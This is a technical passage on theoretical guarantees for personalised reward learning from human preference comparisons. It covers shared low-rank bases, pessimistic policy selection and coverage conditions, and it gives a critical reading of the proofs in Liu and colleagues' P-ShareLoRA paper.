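A simulation by Zhong and colleagues suggests that their bound understates the benefit of sharing. It has 24 users, 24 features and rank 3, and the smallest number of comparisons from any user ranges from 150 to 3,000. The main part of the bound is 38 for the joint model and 24 for separate models, so the guarantee is stronger for separate models. But the joint method had the smaller welfare loss at every sample size, which agrees with its lower parameter count of 6 per user, compared with 24 for separate models. Some of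 this advantage may come from the cautious way of choosing the policy, which only the joint method used.

### The theorem for a general representation

In the more general model of Park and colleagues, user $i$'s reward is $w_i^\top f(e(x,y))$, where $f$ may be a neural network. Their theorem bounds the value gap of a separate policy $\hat\pi_i$ for each user:

$$J(\pi_i^{\text{target}};r_i)-J(\hat\pi_i;r_i)\;\le\;c\,C_i\sqrt{\frac{k\,p}{\psi(2\alpha)^4\,Nn}+\frac{k+\log(N/\delta)}{\psi(2\alpha)^2\,n}} .$$

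The full statement has one more term, which can be arbitrarily small. The factor $C_i$ measures how well user $i$'s comparisons cover the responses of the target policy. The quantity $p$ measures the size of the whole class of reward functions, including the weights of all $N$ users. It is the logarithm of the number of small boxes needed to cover the class, plus $\log(1/\delta)$. (The powers of $\psi$ follow from Park and colleagues' definitions. Their simplified formula for the Bradley-Terry model inverts one of the constants.)

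For a linear representation, $p$ is about $k(d+N)$ times a logarithm, so it is essentially the parameter count. Substituting this into the theorem gives

$$\frac{k\,p}{Nn}\;\approx\;\frac{dk^2}{Nn}+\frac{k^2}{n},$$

which is the same rate as in Zhong and colleagues' theorem, up to logarithms. Both papers also prove that no method can guarantee a value gap below order $\sqrt{k/n}$, so the upper and lower bounds differ by at least a factor of $\sqrt k$. Park and colleagues suggest that the bound is nearly optimal for classes where $p$ is small. But the class includes $k$ free weights for each of $N$ users, so $p$ is normally at least of order $Nk$ and the $k^2/n$ remains.

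### From likelihood to choice probabilities

The proofs of both theorems use a chain of inequalities that starts with the likelihood. The estimate maximises the likelihood, so it fits the observed choices at least as well as the true model does. A model whose choice probabilities are far from the true ones is unlikely to fit that well by chance.

Suppose first that there are only $G$ candidate models. If a candidate's choice probabilities are at an average squared distance $h^2$ from the true ones (measured in a suitable way), its chance of beating the truth on $Nn$ comparisons is at most $e^{-Nnh^2}$. The chance that any candidate with a distance above $h^2$ beats the truth is then at most $Ge^{-Nnh^2}$, which equals $\delta$ when

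$$h^2=\frac{\log(G/\delta)}{Nn} .$$

Real models have continuous parameters, so Park and colleagues cover the class with boxes of width $1/(Nn)$ and count the boxes. Each parameter multiplies the number of boxes by a power of $Nn$, so the logarithm of the number of boxes is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, $p$. The average squared error in choice probabilities is therefore at most of order $p/(Nn)$.

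### From choice probabilities to reward differences

The proof needs bounded rewards because, as with tables, near-certain choices give little information about the size of a reward gap. Bounded rewards keep the log-odds between $-2\alpha$ and $2\alpha$, where the slope of the logistic curve is at least $\psi(2\alpha)$. By the mean value theorem, an error of $\epsilon$ in the probability then implies an error of at most $\epsilon/\psi(2\alpha)$ in the reward difference. The same multiplier appears in the bounds for tables. It reaches about 22,000 at $\alpha = 5$, and no finite multiplier would exist if rewards were unbounded.

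At this point, Park and colleagues have the bound

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb E\Big[\big(\Delta^\top(\hat\theta_i-\theta_i)\big)^2\Big]\;\lesssim\;\frac{p}{\psi(2\alpha)^2\,Nn},$$

written here for linear features. In the example, $p/N$ is about 41 times a logarithm, so the average error does scale with the parameter count. This result needs no user diversity and no minimum number of comparisons, which makes it the most relevant guarantee for users with little data.

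This bound covers only the average error across users. The whole error could still fall on one user, whose squared error would then be $N$ times the average. The guarantee for any particular user would therefore scale with 40,768, ten times the figure for a separate model. To bound each user's error, the proof has to show that the shared basis is accurate.

### From reward differences to parameters

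Let $h = \hat\theta_i - \theta_i$ be the error in a user's reward direction. The average squared error in reward differences is

$$\mathbb E\big[(\Delta^\top h)^2\big]=h^\top\Sigma h\;\ge\;\lambda_{\min}\,\|h\|^2 ,$$

where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $\Sigma$. Dividing by $\lambda_{\min}$ turns an error in reward differences into an error in parameters, which is why coverage matters.

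Suppose that 99% of comparisons differ by one unit in detail and 1% by one unit in formality, so the eigenvalues are 0.99 and 0.01. If Ben's taste for formality is 0.6 but the estimate puts it at 0, the mean squared error in reward differences is only $0.01 \times 0.36 = 0.0036$.

Coverage of all 4,096 directions is a demanding assumption. The eigenvalues of $\Sigma$ add up to the average squared length of $\Delta$, which is at most $4L^2$, so the smallest eigenvalue is at most $4L^2/d$. If $L = 1$, the smallest eigenvalue is below 0.001. Keeping that eigenvalue at 1 would require feature vectors of length 32 or more. With reward directions of length up to 1, the limit on rewards would then be at least 32, and the multiplier $1/\psi(2\alpha)$ would exceed $10^{27}$. The constants hidden by $\lesssim$ can therefore depend heavily on the number of features.

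Zhong and colleagues note that adding a small multiple of the identity matrix to $\Sigma$ extends their results to features without full coverage. The added term makes the inequality usable but provides no information about directions in which the compared features do not differ.

### From parameters to the shared space

The Davis-Kahan theorem converts an error in a matrix into an error in the space its columns span. When both matrices have rank exactly $k$, a short argument suffices. Let $\hat P$ be the projection onto the estimated space. Every column of $\hat\Theta$ lies in that space, so $(I-\hat P)\hat\Theta=0$ and

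$$(I-\hat P)\Theta=(I-\hat P)(\Theta-\hat\Theta) .$$

The right side is no larger than $\|\hat\Theta-\Theta\|_F$. The left side equals $(I-\hat P)VW$, which is at least $\mathrm{dist}(\hat V,V)$ times the $k$-th singular value of $W$. Because $V$ has orthonormal columns, $\Theta$ has the same singular values as $W$, and therefore

$$\mathrm{dist}(\hat V,V)\;\le\;\frac{\|\hat\Theta-\Theta\|_F}{\sigma_k(\Theta)} .$$

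For Ada, Ben and Cleo, whose weights are 2, 1 and −1, the singular value is $\sqrt6 \approx 2.45$. If the total error in their three reward directions is 0.5, the estimated line is within 12 degrees of the true one. If their weights were a tenth as large, the same error would leave the line completely undetermined.

The $k^2$ in the theorems also comes from dividing by $\sigma_k(\Theta)$. If the weights have length about 1 and are spread evenly over $k$ directions, their average square in each direction is about $1/k$, so the squared subspace distance is about $k$ times the average squared parameter error. Multiplying $k(d+N)/(Nn)$ by $k$ gives $dk^2/(Nn)+k^2/n$.

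A neural network has no basis matrix to which the theorem could apply, so Park and colleagues assume that if two representations give similar rewards on average for a diverse set of users, then some rotation makes the representations similar on every possible response. They derive this from coverage for linear representations, but it is a strong assumption for neural networks, because two networks can agree on the training responses and differ elsewhere.

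### From the shared space to each user's weights

Given an estimated basis, finding one user's weights is a logistic regression with $k$ unknowns. Park and colleagues split the error into one part from error in the basis and another from randomness in the user's choices. The first part shrinks as users are added. The square of the second is of order $(k+\log(N/\delta))/n$, where the logarithm makes the bound hold for all $N$ users at once. For linear features, replacing the true covariance with a user's sample covariance requires roughly $d$ comparisons per user, so this theorem shares the main limitation of Zhong and colleagues' result.

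The $k/n$ remains however many users there are. Suppose that infinitely many other users have revealed $V$ exactly. Ben's weights still affect only Ben's choices, and he has made only $n$ of them. If those choices are close to even, each one carries a quarter of the information that it would carry if Ben reported the reward difference with noise of variance 1. Standard large-sample theory then gives an average squared error in reward differences of about

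$$\frac{4k}{n} .$$

With $k = 8$ and 100 comparisons, the root-mean-square error is 0.57. Reducing it to 0.1 takes 3,200 comparisons. A separate model with 4,096 weights would need about 1.6 million to reach the same error. The shared basis greatly reduces the number of comparisons needed from Ben, but he still has to provide some.

Avoiding this requires an assumption about the weights. For example, Park and colleagues also analyse a method that sorts users into clusters and fits one reward to each. Their bound for this method includes a term for disagreement within clusters, which more data does not remove. The rest of the bound falls only as $n^{-1/4}$, so halving it takes 16 times as many comparisons.

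### From rewards to a policy

An estimated reward can be accurate on the comparison data and still lead to a poor policy. Suppose response A has beaten B in thousands of comparisons, while C has appeared once and won. Maximum likelihood may give C the highest reward the limits allow, and a policy that maximises the estimated reward would then choose C. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four responses in which such a policy has an expected value gap of at least 0.1 for every sample size above 1.

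Their remedy is pessimism. The method forms a confidence set of reward directions that are consistent with the data, scores each policy by its lowest value within that set, and picks the policy with the best score. For a linear reward, the score of policy $\pi$ is

$$\hat J(\pi)=(\bar e_\pi-v)^\top\hat\theta-\rho\,\big\|\Sigma^{-1/2}(\bar e_\pi-v)\big\| ,$$

where $\bar e_\pi$ is the average feature vector of the policy's responses, $v$ is a fixed reference vector, $\rho$ is the bound on the reward error, and $\Sigma$ now comes from the observed comparisons. The penalty is large if the policy moves the features in directions that the comparisons rarely varied.

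The proof splits the value gap of the chosen policy $\hat\pi$ into three parts:

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)=\big[J(\pi^*)-\hat J(\pi^*)\big]+\big[\hat J(\pi^*)-\hat J(\hat\pi)\big]+\big[\hat J(\hat\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\big].$$

The middle bracket is at most zero because $\hat\pi$ has the highest score. The last bracket is at most zero whenever the confidence set contains the truth, since the score is then an underestimate. This leaves the error for the target policy $\pi^*$, which is at most $2\rho\,\|\Sigma^{-1/2}(\bar e_{\pi^*}-v)\|$. The data therefore need to cover the target policy's responses, but not every response a policy might produce.

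The reference vector $v$ matters because comparisons reveal only differences in reward. Zhu and colleagues give an example with two responses whose features are $(1,1)$ and $(1,0)$. Their difference is $(0,1)$, so the first feature never varies in the data. With $v = 0$ the penalty is unbounded, even though the first feature cannot affect the choice between the two responses. With $v = (1,0)$ the penalty is bounded.

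Coverage can still cancel much of the benefit of sharing. Averaged over the data, $\|\Sigma^{-1/2}\Delta\|^2$ equals the number of dimensions. A policy that changes the features by as much as a typical comparison would therefore multiply the reward error by about $\sqrt{4096}=64$ in 4096 dimensions, and by about $\sqrt{8}\approx 2.8$ in the eight-dimensional shared space.

Park and colleagues define coverage directly through rewards. Their factor $C_i$ is the reward error on the target policy's responses relative to the error on the comparison data. This factor is at most the square root of the largest ratio of a response's probability under the target policy to its probability in the data. The usual penalty for drifting from the original model limits this ratio. With $\beta = 5$, rewards between −1 and 1, and data drawn from the original model, the ratio is at most $e^{10}$ and $C_i$ is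 at most 148. Zhu and colleagues see the penalty as a practical substitute for pessimism, which is hard to compute for neural networks. Park and colleagues omitted the pessimistic correction from their experiments.

Zhong and colleagues' theorem bounds the value gap of a single policy shared by all users. The bound depends on $k$, $d$, $N$ and $n$ in the same way as their bound on rewards, but is multiplied by the coverage factor of the worst-covered user. The rate is the same whether the policy maximises the average of users' values, their geometric mean or the value of the worst-off user.

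### Weights computed from user descriptions

Lee, Sun and Liu (2024), in *Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, compute the weights from information about the user, such as age or education. If $x_i$ is a vector of $m$ such facts, the reward is

$$r_i(x,y)=x_i^\top A\,e(x,y),$$

where the $m \times d$ matrix $A$ has rank $k$. Their value gap is of order $\sqrt{((m+d)k+\log(1/\delta))/n_{\text{total}}}$, where $n_{\text{total}}$ counts everyone's comparisons. Each user no longer adds $k$ unknowns. With 20 facts per user, the example has 32,928 parameters in its two factors for any number of users, and the error can fall to zero even if each user makes only one comparison.

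The drawback is that two people with the same description must have the same reward. Giving each user a separate indicator as their description removes this restriction, but then $m = N$ and the parameter count returns to $(N+d)k = 40{,}768$.

Lee and colleagues also compute the pessimistic penalty after projecting the problem onto the estimated low-dimensional space. This avoids a penalty that scales with the full original dimension, but the confidence set has to allow for errors in the projection.

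### Sharing between groups

*SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) applies the shared basis to known groups of annotators. Each group's weights are non-negative and sum to one, and the policy maximises the reward of the worst-off group. The method is meant to help small minorities. The earlier MaxMin-RLHF method has too little data for them because it fits a separate reward to each group.

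Their main lemma bounds every group's reward error by a multiple of $\sqrt{(d+\log(1/\delta))/n_{\text{total}}}$. This bound does not depend on the group's own size, which cannot be right in general. If a group has made only one comparison, data from other groups cannot determine its weights, for the same reason that the $k/n$ term remains for individual users. The problem is clearest when there are at least as many shared directions as groups. Each group can then have its own column, so the shared model permits exactly the same rewards as separate models. Joint maximum likelihood therefore gives the same estimates as separate fits, with the same error.

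Another theorem states that the shared method has a strictly smaller value gap than separate fits. It assumes that some reward gap stays above a positive number for every permitted basis. But the permitted set includes the zero matrix, which makes every reward gap zero, so the assumption never holds as written.

The experiments still show a benefit for small minorities. In the film-review task, the majority prefers short texts and the minority wants texts that are mainly positive but also short. In the mathematics task, both groups value correct answers, but the majority wants brevity and the minority wants detailed step-by-step reasoning. The researchers used formulas to define both sets of preferences. The table gives the minority's average score under the final policy. Training on the true rewards gives scores of 0.808 for reviews and 0.415 for mathematics.

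| Minority share of data | Reviews, separate | Reviews, shared | Mathematics, separate | Mathematics, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | not tested | not tested | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

In the mathematics task, sharing helps when the minority is 10% or smaller and hurts when it is larger. These differences cannot come from the low-rank restriction, because Mukherjee and colleagues used 2 shared directions for reviews and 16 for mathematics, with only two groups in each task. The training procedure is a more likely cause. For example, the extra shared layer may change which solution the optimiser reaches.

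## Theorems for approximate low rank and a pretrained starting model

The theorems of the previous section assume that every user's reward direction lies exactly in one shared $k$-dimensional space, which is unlikely to hold for real preferences. Liu and colleagues replace this assumption with error terms that grow with the distance between the users' true rewards and the best low-rank model. Their method, P-ShareLoRA (personalised LoRA with a shared component), also starts from fixed reference parameters, such as those of a base reward model, and learns only a low-rank correction to them.

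### A reference plus a shared correction

LoRA corrects the parameter matrices inside a neural network, so user $i$ now has a $d_1 \times d_2$ matrix of parameters $\Theta_i$, where the linear model had a vector. P-ShareLoRA sets

$$\Theta_i = \Theta_0 + V W_i .$$

The reference $\Theta_0$ stays fixed. All users share the $d_1 \times k$ factor $V$, and each user has their own $k \times d_2$ factor $W_i$. The linear model is the case $d_2 = 1$, in which $W_i$ is the weight vector $w_i$. Joint maximum likelihood again estimates $V$ and all the $W_i$. The theorems allow a different reference for each user, but the proofs and the rest of this section use a common one.

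The reward can be any smooth function of the parameters. For every response, its gradient with respect to the parameters has length at most $L_1$, and its second derivatives are at most $L_2$. Each user's parameters have length at most $B$, and so does each correction, with length measured by $\|\cdot\|_F$. Close to the reference, such a reward is nearly linear in the correction:

$$r_{\Theta_0 + VW_i}(x,y) \approx r_{\Theta_0}(x,y) + \langle \nabla r_{\Theta_0}(x,y),\, VW_i\rangle .$$

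The error of this approximation is at most $\tfrac12 L_2\|VW_i\|_F^2$. The gradient serves as the features, so the linear model is a good approximation as long as the corrections are small.

The policy step is pessimistic, like that of Zhu and colleagues. Here each user's confidence set contains all corrections within a fixed distance of the estimated correction.

### What sharing saves

Liu and colleagues compare three ways of fitting reward models for $N$ users. Full fine-tuning gives each user a free $d_1 \times d_2$ matrix. Separate LoRA gives each user a low-rank correction with its own two factors. P-ShareLoRA has all users share one of the two factors. In each case, $p$, the measure of model-class size from the previous section, is at most on the order of the number of parameters times $\log(Nn/\delta)$.

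The table shows the number of parameters per user, with 1,000 users, for a square matrix with rank 32 (the rank Liu and colleagues used in their experiments) and for the linear model with rank 8.

| Method | Total parameters | Per user, 4,096 × 4,096 matrix | Per user, 4,096 linear features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | $N d_1 d_2$ | 16,777,216 | 4,096 |
| Separate low-rank corrections | $Nk(d_1+d_2)$ | 262,144 | 4,096 |
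| Shared low-rank corrections | $k(d_1+Nd_2)$ | 131,203 | 41 |

(A single vector always has rank 1, so in the last column a separate low-rank correction is no restriction, and the general formula overcounts.)

For a square matrix, most of the reduction in parameter count comes from the low rank itself. Sharing one factor can at most halve the count, because every user still has a private factor of the same size. In the linear model, the private part is only eight numbers, so nearly all of the reduction comes from sharing. P-ShareLoRA therefore gains much over separate LoRA only if $d_2$ is much smaller than $d_1$.

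### The residual, ν and tail energy

The theorems depend on the users' true parameters only through the residual, the truth minus the reference:

$$\Gamma_i = \Theta_i - \Theta_0 .$$

Place the residuals of all users side by side in a $d_1 \times Nd_2$ matrix $\Gamma$ with singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$, and define

$$\nu = \frac{\sigma_k^2}{N}, \qquad T = \sum_{j>k}\sigma_j^2 .$$

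The tail energy $T$ is the total squared error of the best rank-$k$ approximation to $\Gamma$, so it is zero exactly when a shared correction of rank $k$ can represent every user. From here on, the columns of $V$ are the $k$ leading left singular vectors of $\Gamma$, and $VW_i$ is user $i$'s part of the best approximation. User $i$'s leftover error is $b_i = \|\Gamma_i - VW_i\|_F^2$, and these errors sum to $T$.

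The number $\nu$ measures how strongly the residuals vary along the weakest of the $k$ shared directions. If the linear model holds exactly and $\Theta_0 = 0$, it is the smallest eigenvalue of $\frac1N\sum_i w_iw_i^\top$, the usual measure of user diversity. If no residual is longer than $B$, the squared singular values add up to at most $NB^2$, so $\nu \le B^2/k$ and $\nu$ cannot be large when $k$ is large.

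A large $\nu$ requires users who differ in all $k$ directions, and a small $T$ requires that they differ little in any others. Liu and colleagues call $\nu$ a condition number and interpret a large value as a sign that the users are similar, which is misleading. If all users of a linear model have the same residual, then $\Gamma$ has rank 1, $\nu$ is zero for every $k \ge 2$, and the bounds below are infinite.

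### The theorem for the shared directions

Theorem 4.1 bounds the subspace distance between the estimated factor $\hat V$ (with orthonormal columns) and the best one. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\mathrm{dist}(\hat V, V) \;\le\; c_1\sqrt{\frac{p}{Nn\nu} + \frac1\nu\sqrt{\frac TN}} .$$

The sampling term, $p/(Nn\nu)$, shrinks as users make more comparisons. The bias term, $\frac1\nu\sqrt{T/N}$, does not depend on the number of comparisons and vanishes only if the tail energy is zero. Both terms contain $1/\nu$ because a direction in which users barely vary is easy to confuse with noise or the tail.

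The proof follows the previous section's argument except at the start. The true rewards may now lie outside the model class, so the estimate is only guaranteed to fit the observed choices at least as well as the best low-rank approximation does.

Liu and colleagues therefore bound how much worse than the truth this approximation can fit. User $i$'s reward differences change by at most $2L_1\sqrt{b_i}$ when $VW_i$ replaces $\Gamma_i$. The logarithm of the logistic function has a slope of at most 1, so each log-probability changes by no more than this. Averaged over users, the loss per comparison is at most $2L_1\sqrt{T/N}$. The average squared error in choice probabilities is then at most of order

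$$\frac{p}{Nn} + \sqrt{\frac TN} .$$

Converting this to an error in parameters and dividing by $\sigma_k^2 = N\nu$, as the Davis-Kahan theorem requires, gives the theorem.

### The theorem for each user's policy

Theorem 4.2 bounds the value gap of user $i$'s policy. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$J(\pi_i^{\text{target}};r_i)-J(\hat\pi_i;r_i)\;\le\; c_2\sqrt{\frac{p}{Nn\nu}+\frac{kd_2+\log(N/\delta)}{n}+\frac1\nu\sqrt{\frac TN}+b_i}\;.$$

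The sampling and bias terms come from the error in the shared factor. The term with $kd_2$ is the error from estimating the user's own factor from $n$ comparisons, and it corresponds to the $k/n$ in the linear model. The leftover $b_i$ is the part of this user's residual that the best shared correction misses. It varies between users, so the guarantee is weaker for those whose tastes fit the shared directions poorly. The "constant" $c_2$ includes the coverage factor $C_i$ of the target policy, which can be large.

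The leftovers average $T/N$ across users, which is smaller than the bias term when $N \ge \nu^2T$. Liu and colleagues therefore omit $b_i$ from their bound on the average value gap.

The personal term rarely determines the size of the bound. The class size $p$ counts the private factors of all $N$ users, so the sampling term contains $kd_2/(n\nu)$ regardless of the number of users, and this exceeds $kd_2/n$ whenever $\nu$ is below 1. In the linear model, weights of length 1 spread evenly over the $k$ directions give $\nu = 1/k$. The sampling term then matches, up to a logarithmic factor, the rate that Zhong et al. and Park et al. proved for exact low rank. The extra generality therefore does not worsen the dependence on sample size in the linear case.

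The bound is much less favourable for neural networks. Liu and colleagues trained on 5,373 comparisons per user, but a single square matrix of the size in the table gives each user 131,072 private parameters. The ratio $kd_2/n$ is therefore about 24, so the bound is useful only if its constants are very small.

The bias can also dominate. It contributes $(T/N)^{1/4}/\sqrt\nu$ to the value gap. With $\nu = 1$ and $c_2 = 1$, keeping this contribution to at most 0.1 requires $T/N \le 0.0001$, so the root-mean-square leftover per user can be at most 0.01.

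The policy theorem makes one further assumption, called uniform concentration. It requires that, for any two reward functions in the class, the average squared gap between their reward differences on the observed comparisons is at least 0.9 times its expected value. (The version published at the AISTATS conference also requires it to be at most 1.1 times the expected value.) Liu and colleagues call this assumption mild, and it holds once there are enough comparisons. But in a linear model with full coverage, it fails whenever a user has made fewer than $d$ comparisons, because two different rewards can then agree on all of them. The theorems for exact low rank have the same limitation.

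### A worked example with 100 users

Suppose that there are 100 users with linear rewards and the model has one shared direction, so $N = 100$ and $k = 1$. All users share a common taste, a unit vector $m$. Half of them also like a feature $v$, at right angles to $m$, and the other half dislike it equally:

$$\theta_i = m + 0.5v \quad\text{or}\quad \theta_i = m - 0.5v .$$

With a zero reference, the residuals are these vectors. Every user has a coefficient of 1 on $m$, which gives a singular value of $\sqrt{100 \times 1^2} = 10$. The coefficients on $v$ are ±0.5, so the other singular value is $\sqrt{100 \times 0.5^2} = 5$. The cross terms cancel because equal numbers of users have +0.5 and −0.5. So $\nu = 100/100 = 1$, the tail energy is 25, and the bias term is $\sqrt{25/100} = 0.5$.

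The best single direction is $m$, and every user has the same weight on it. The fitted model therefore gives all 100 users the same reward, so it captures no personal differences even though it is nominally personalised. Each user's leftover is $0.5^2 = 0.25$.

If the reference is $m$, the residuals are $\pm0.5v$. The only non-zero singular value is 5, so the tail energy and the bias are zero, and the model represents everyone exactly. But $\nu$ falls to $25/100 = 0.25$, which makes the sampling term four times as large for the same $p$.

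Base reward models are never perfect, so suppose that the reference differs from $m$ by 0.3 in a third direction $u$, at right angles to both $m$ and $v$. Each residual is now $\pm0.5v$ plus the same error of length 0.3 along $u$. The singular values are 5 and 3. The model uses its one direction for $v$ and keeps the personal differences, leaving only the shared error of the reference, with a leftover of 0.09 per user. Yet the bias term is

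$$\frac{1}{0.25}\sqrt{\frac{9}{100}} = 1.2 .$$

| Reference | Singular values | ν | Tail energy | Bias term | Leftover per user | Personal differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 10 and 5 | 1 | 25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | lost |
| $m$ | 5 and 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | kept |
| Off by 0.3 | 5 and 3 | 0.25 | 9 | 1.2 | 0.09 | kept |

The imperfect reference allows a much better fit than the zero reference, but its bias term is more than twice as large, so the reference with the smaller bound is not necessarily the better one.

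The leftovers also show how much data separate models would need to do better. By the large-sample formula from the previous section, a separate model with 4,096 weights has an average squared error of about $4 \times 4{,}096/n$. If the feature differences have variance 1 in every direction, this error drops below the zero reference's leftover of 0.25 only after about 65,500 comparisons per user, and below the imperfect reference's 0.09 after about 182,000. At realistic sample sizes, a separate model's error from having too little data is therefore larger than the error from what low rank cannot represent.

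### How much a pretrained reference can help

Liu and colleagues first prove their results for a zero reference, in an appendix called "Training from Scratch", and then extend them to a pretrained one. The two sets of bounds have the same form and the same class size $p$. They do not prove that a pretrained reference is better. The reference affects the bounds only through the residual, which determines $\nu$, the tail energy and the leftovers.

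In the linear model, a good reference reduces the number of shared directions needed by at most one. A common reference subtracts the same vector from every column of the parameter matrix, which changes its rank by at most 1. A model with any reference and $k$ directions therefore has at least as much tail energy as a model with a zero reference and $k+1$ directions. In the example, a zero reference with two directions gives the same tail energy of zero and the same $\nu = 0.25$ as the reference $m$ with one direction. The extra direction adds $d + N$ parameters, or about five per user with 4,096 features and 1,000 users.

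The advantage can be much greater for parameter matrices, because subtracting a $d_1 \times d_2$ reference matrix from each user's block can change the rank by as much as $\min(d_1, d_2)$. A pretrained network may contain common structure that a model starting from zero would need thousands of shared directions to represent.

The best common reference for a linear model is the average of the users' true parameters, for the same reason that principal component analysis begins by subtracting the mean. A base reward model trained on the same users' pooled comparisons is close to this average but not equal to it. Suppose that every comparison in the example has the feature difference $m+v$ or $m-v$. On each comparison, half the users choose the first response with probability $\sigma(1.5) = 82\%$ and the other half with probability $\sigma(0.5) = 62\%$. The pooled rate is 72%, which corresponds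 to log-odds of 0.94, so the pooled reward is $0.94m$ instead of $m$. The tail energy is then about 0.3 and the bias term about 0.22.

A base model trained on other people may have a larger error. If its error in the direction $u$ were 0.6 instead of 0.3, the singular values would be 6 and 5. The single shared direction would then correct the reference, and the personal differences would be lost again. With one shared direction, a reference preserves personalisation only if its common error is smaller than the differences between users.

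### The bias term grows as the task gets easier

The remaining points come from an independent reading of the proofs. Liu and colleagues do not discuss them.

Multiplying every residual by a factor $s$ below 1 moves all users closer to the reference. This makes the rewards easier to learn, since even the squared error of a model with no correction is multiplied by $s^2$. But $\nu$ is also multiplied by $s^2$, and $\sqrt{T/N}$ only by $s$, so the printed bias term grows as $1/s$. If the residuals in the example with the imperfect reference are a tenth as large, the bias term rises from 1.2 to 12, even though ignoring the users' differences altogether would give a squared parameter error of only $0.05^2 + 0.03^2 = 0.0034$.

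The cause is a shortcut in the proof of the policy theorem. An error in the shared factor affects user $i$ only in proportion to the size of their own factor, since

$$\|(\hat V - V)W_i\|_F \le \|\hat V - V\|\,\|W_i\|_F .$$

The proof first uses $\|W_i\|_F^2$ correctly (equation B.5 in the paper), but later replaces it with the fixed bound $B^2$ (equation B.20), which doesn't shrink with the residuals as the true norm does.

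Keeping the norm turns the bias term into

$$\frac{\|W_i\|_F^2}{\nu}\sqrt{\frac TN},$$

which falls in proportion to $s$. The proof makes the same replacement in two other places, and the norm can stay in those as well. This repairs the direction of the effect in the policy theorem. The theorem for the shared directions has no user weights, so there the $1/s$ remains.

The table applies the repair to the example. The last row is the imperfect reference with all residuals a tenth as large.

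| Reference | Printed bias term | Bias term with the norm kept | Leftover per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| $m$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Off by 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| Off by 0.3, residuals a tenth as large | 12 | 0.03 | 0.0009 |

The repaired term puts the references in the right order, but in the last row it is still 33 times the leftover. The rest of the excess comes from the step that bounds how badly the best low-rank model fits, which adds up the largest possible changes in log-probability. These changes are proportional to the error in the reward. But the true model maximises the expected log-likelihood, so a small error lowers the expected log-likelihood only in proportion to the square of the error. For the Bradley-Terry model, an error of $\epsilon$ in a reward difference lowers it by at most $\epsilon^2/8$.

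A standard concentration argument should then let us replace $\sqrt{T/N}$ with $T/N$ in both theorems. For the shared directions, the bias term becomes $T/(N\nu) = T/\sigma_k^2$, which does not change when all residuals shrink by the same factor. For the policies, if we also keep the norm, the bias term equals the leftover in all four rows of the table.

The repair also changes what the theorem implies about pretrained references. With the norm kept, the sampling term contains $\|W_i\|_F^2/\nu$ instead of $1/\nu$ (apart from constants). Its average over users is

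$$\frac{\sigma_1^2+\dots+\sigma_k^2}{\sigma_k^2},$$

which is at least $k$ and is large when one shared direction is much stronger than another. In the example, a zero reference with two directions gives $(100+25)/25 = 5$, because the common taste is so much stronger than the personal one. The reference $m$ with one direction gives 1 and also needs half as many parameters, so its sampling term is ten times smaller. The printed factor $1/\nu$ is 4 in both cases and shows only the saving in parameters.

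### Coverage is missing from the assumptions

Both theorems depend on the inference that two sets of parameters must be similar if they lead to similar choice probabilities. Liu and colleagues justify this step by the mean value theorem, but their smoothness assumption cannot support it. The assumption puts an upper limit on how fast the reward changes as the parameters change, and the step requires a lower limit.

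A reward function that is zero for every response and every parameter value is smooth. The model then predicts a 50% chance of choosing each response whatever the parameters are, so the choices contain no information about them. In a linear model, the coverage condition rules this out.

Neural networks have this problem even with unlimited and varied data. Liu and colleagues apply their corrections to the query and key matrices of a transformer, the network design behind most language models. The network uses queries and keys only through their inner products, so doubling a few rows of the query matrix and halving the matching rows of the key matrix leaves every reward unchanged. This is a low-rank change to both matrices, and no set of comparisons can reveal it. A bound on the distance between parameters therefore cannot hold without some rule for choosing among equivalent parameters.

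Estimating each user's own factor also requires coverage. To bound the error in $\hat W_i$, the proof uses an upper bound on the curvature of the log-likelihood. That implies a lower bound on the distance between the estimate and the target, but the paper states the inequality the other way round (equation B.10). An upper bound on the distance requires the log-likelihood to curve downwards by some minimum amount in every direction of $W_i$. For a linear reward, this minimum is $\psi(2\alpha)$ times the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance of the feature differences within the shared space. For a nonlinear reward, the curvature from the data must also outweigh the effect of the reward's own second derivatives. The published version by Liu and colleagues has the same inequality and also uses the mean value theorem to justify it.

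The proof also has two smaller gaps. First, it treats $\hat V$ as fixed when it bounds the noise in user $i$'s choices, although $\hat V$ was estimated partly from those choices. Estimating $\hat V$ from half of each user's comparisons and $\hat W_i$ from the other half would solve this. Second, the radius of the pessimistic policy's set of corrections is based on the smallest leftover of any user, so the set may exclude the true reward of users with larger leftovers, which would break the argument for pessimism. The radius also depends on $\nu$ and $T$, which are unknown in practice.

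These gaps matter less for linear features. Zhong and colleagues' coverage condition makes the step to parameters valid, and the curvature inequality is unnecessary because a linear reward's second derivatives are zero. The argument appears to work with that condition, split data and a larger radius for the pessimistic set. For neural networks, the theorems are better read as holding only if the comparisons determine the parameters, which is hard to check and often false.

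The bound on the average error in reward differences across users avoids part of the problem, because it is derived before the step that bounds the error in the parameters. Approximate low rank adds only a term of order $\sqrt{T/N}$ to this bound.

### How the sample size depends on the target accuracy

After the theorems, Liu and colleagues convert their bound into a number of comparisons. To bring the average value gap down to $\epsilon$ plus a bias of $(T/N)^{1/4}$, they state that each user must make

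$$n = O\!\left(\frac{k(d_1+Nd_2)}{N\epsilon}\log\frac N\delta\right)$$

comparisons. But the value gap in their theorem is proportional to $1/\sqrt n$. Setting it equal to $\epsilon$ and solving for $n$ gives $1/\epsilon^2$, not $1/\epsilon$. The formula would be correct if $\epsilon$ were the squared gap, but the remark defines it as the gap itself.

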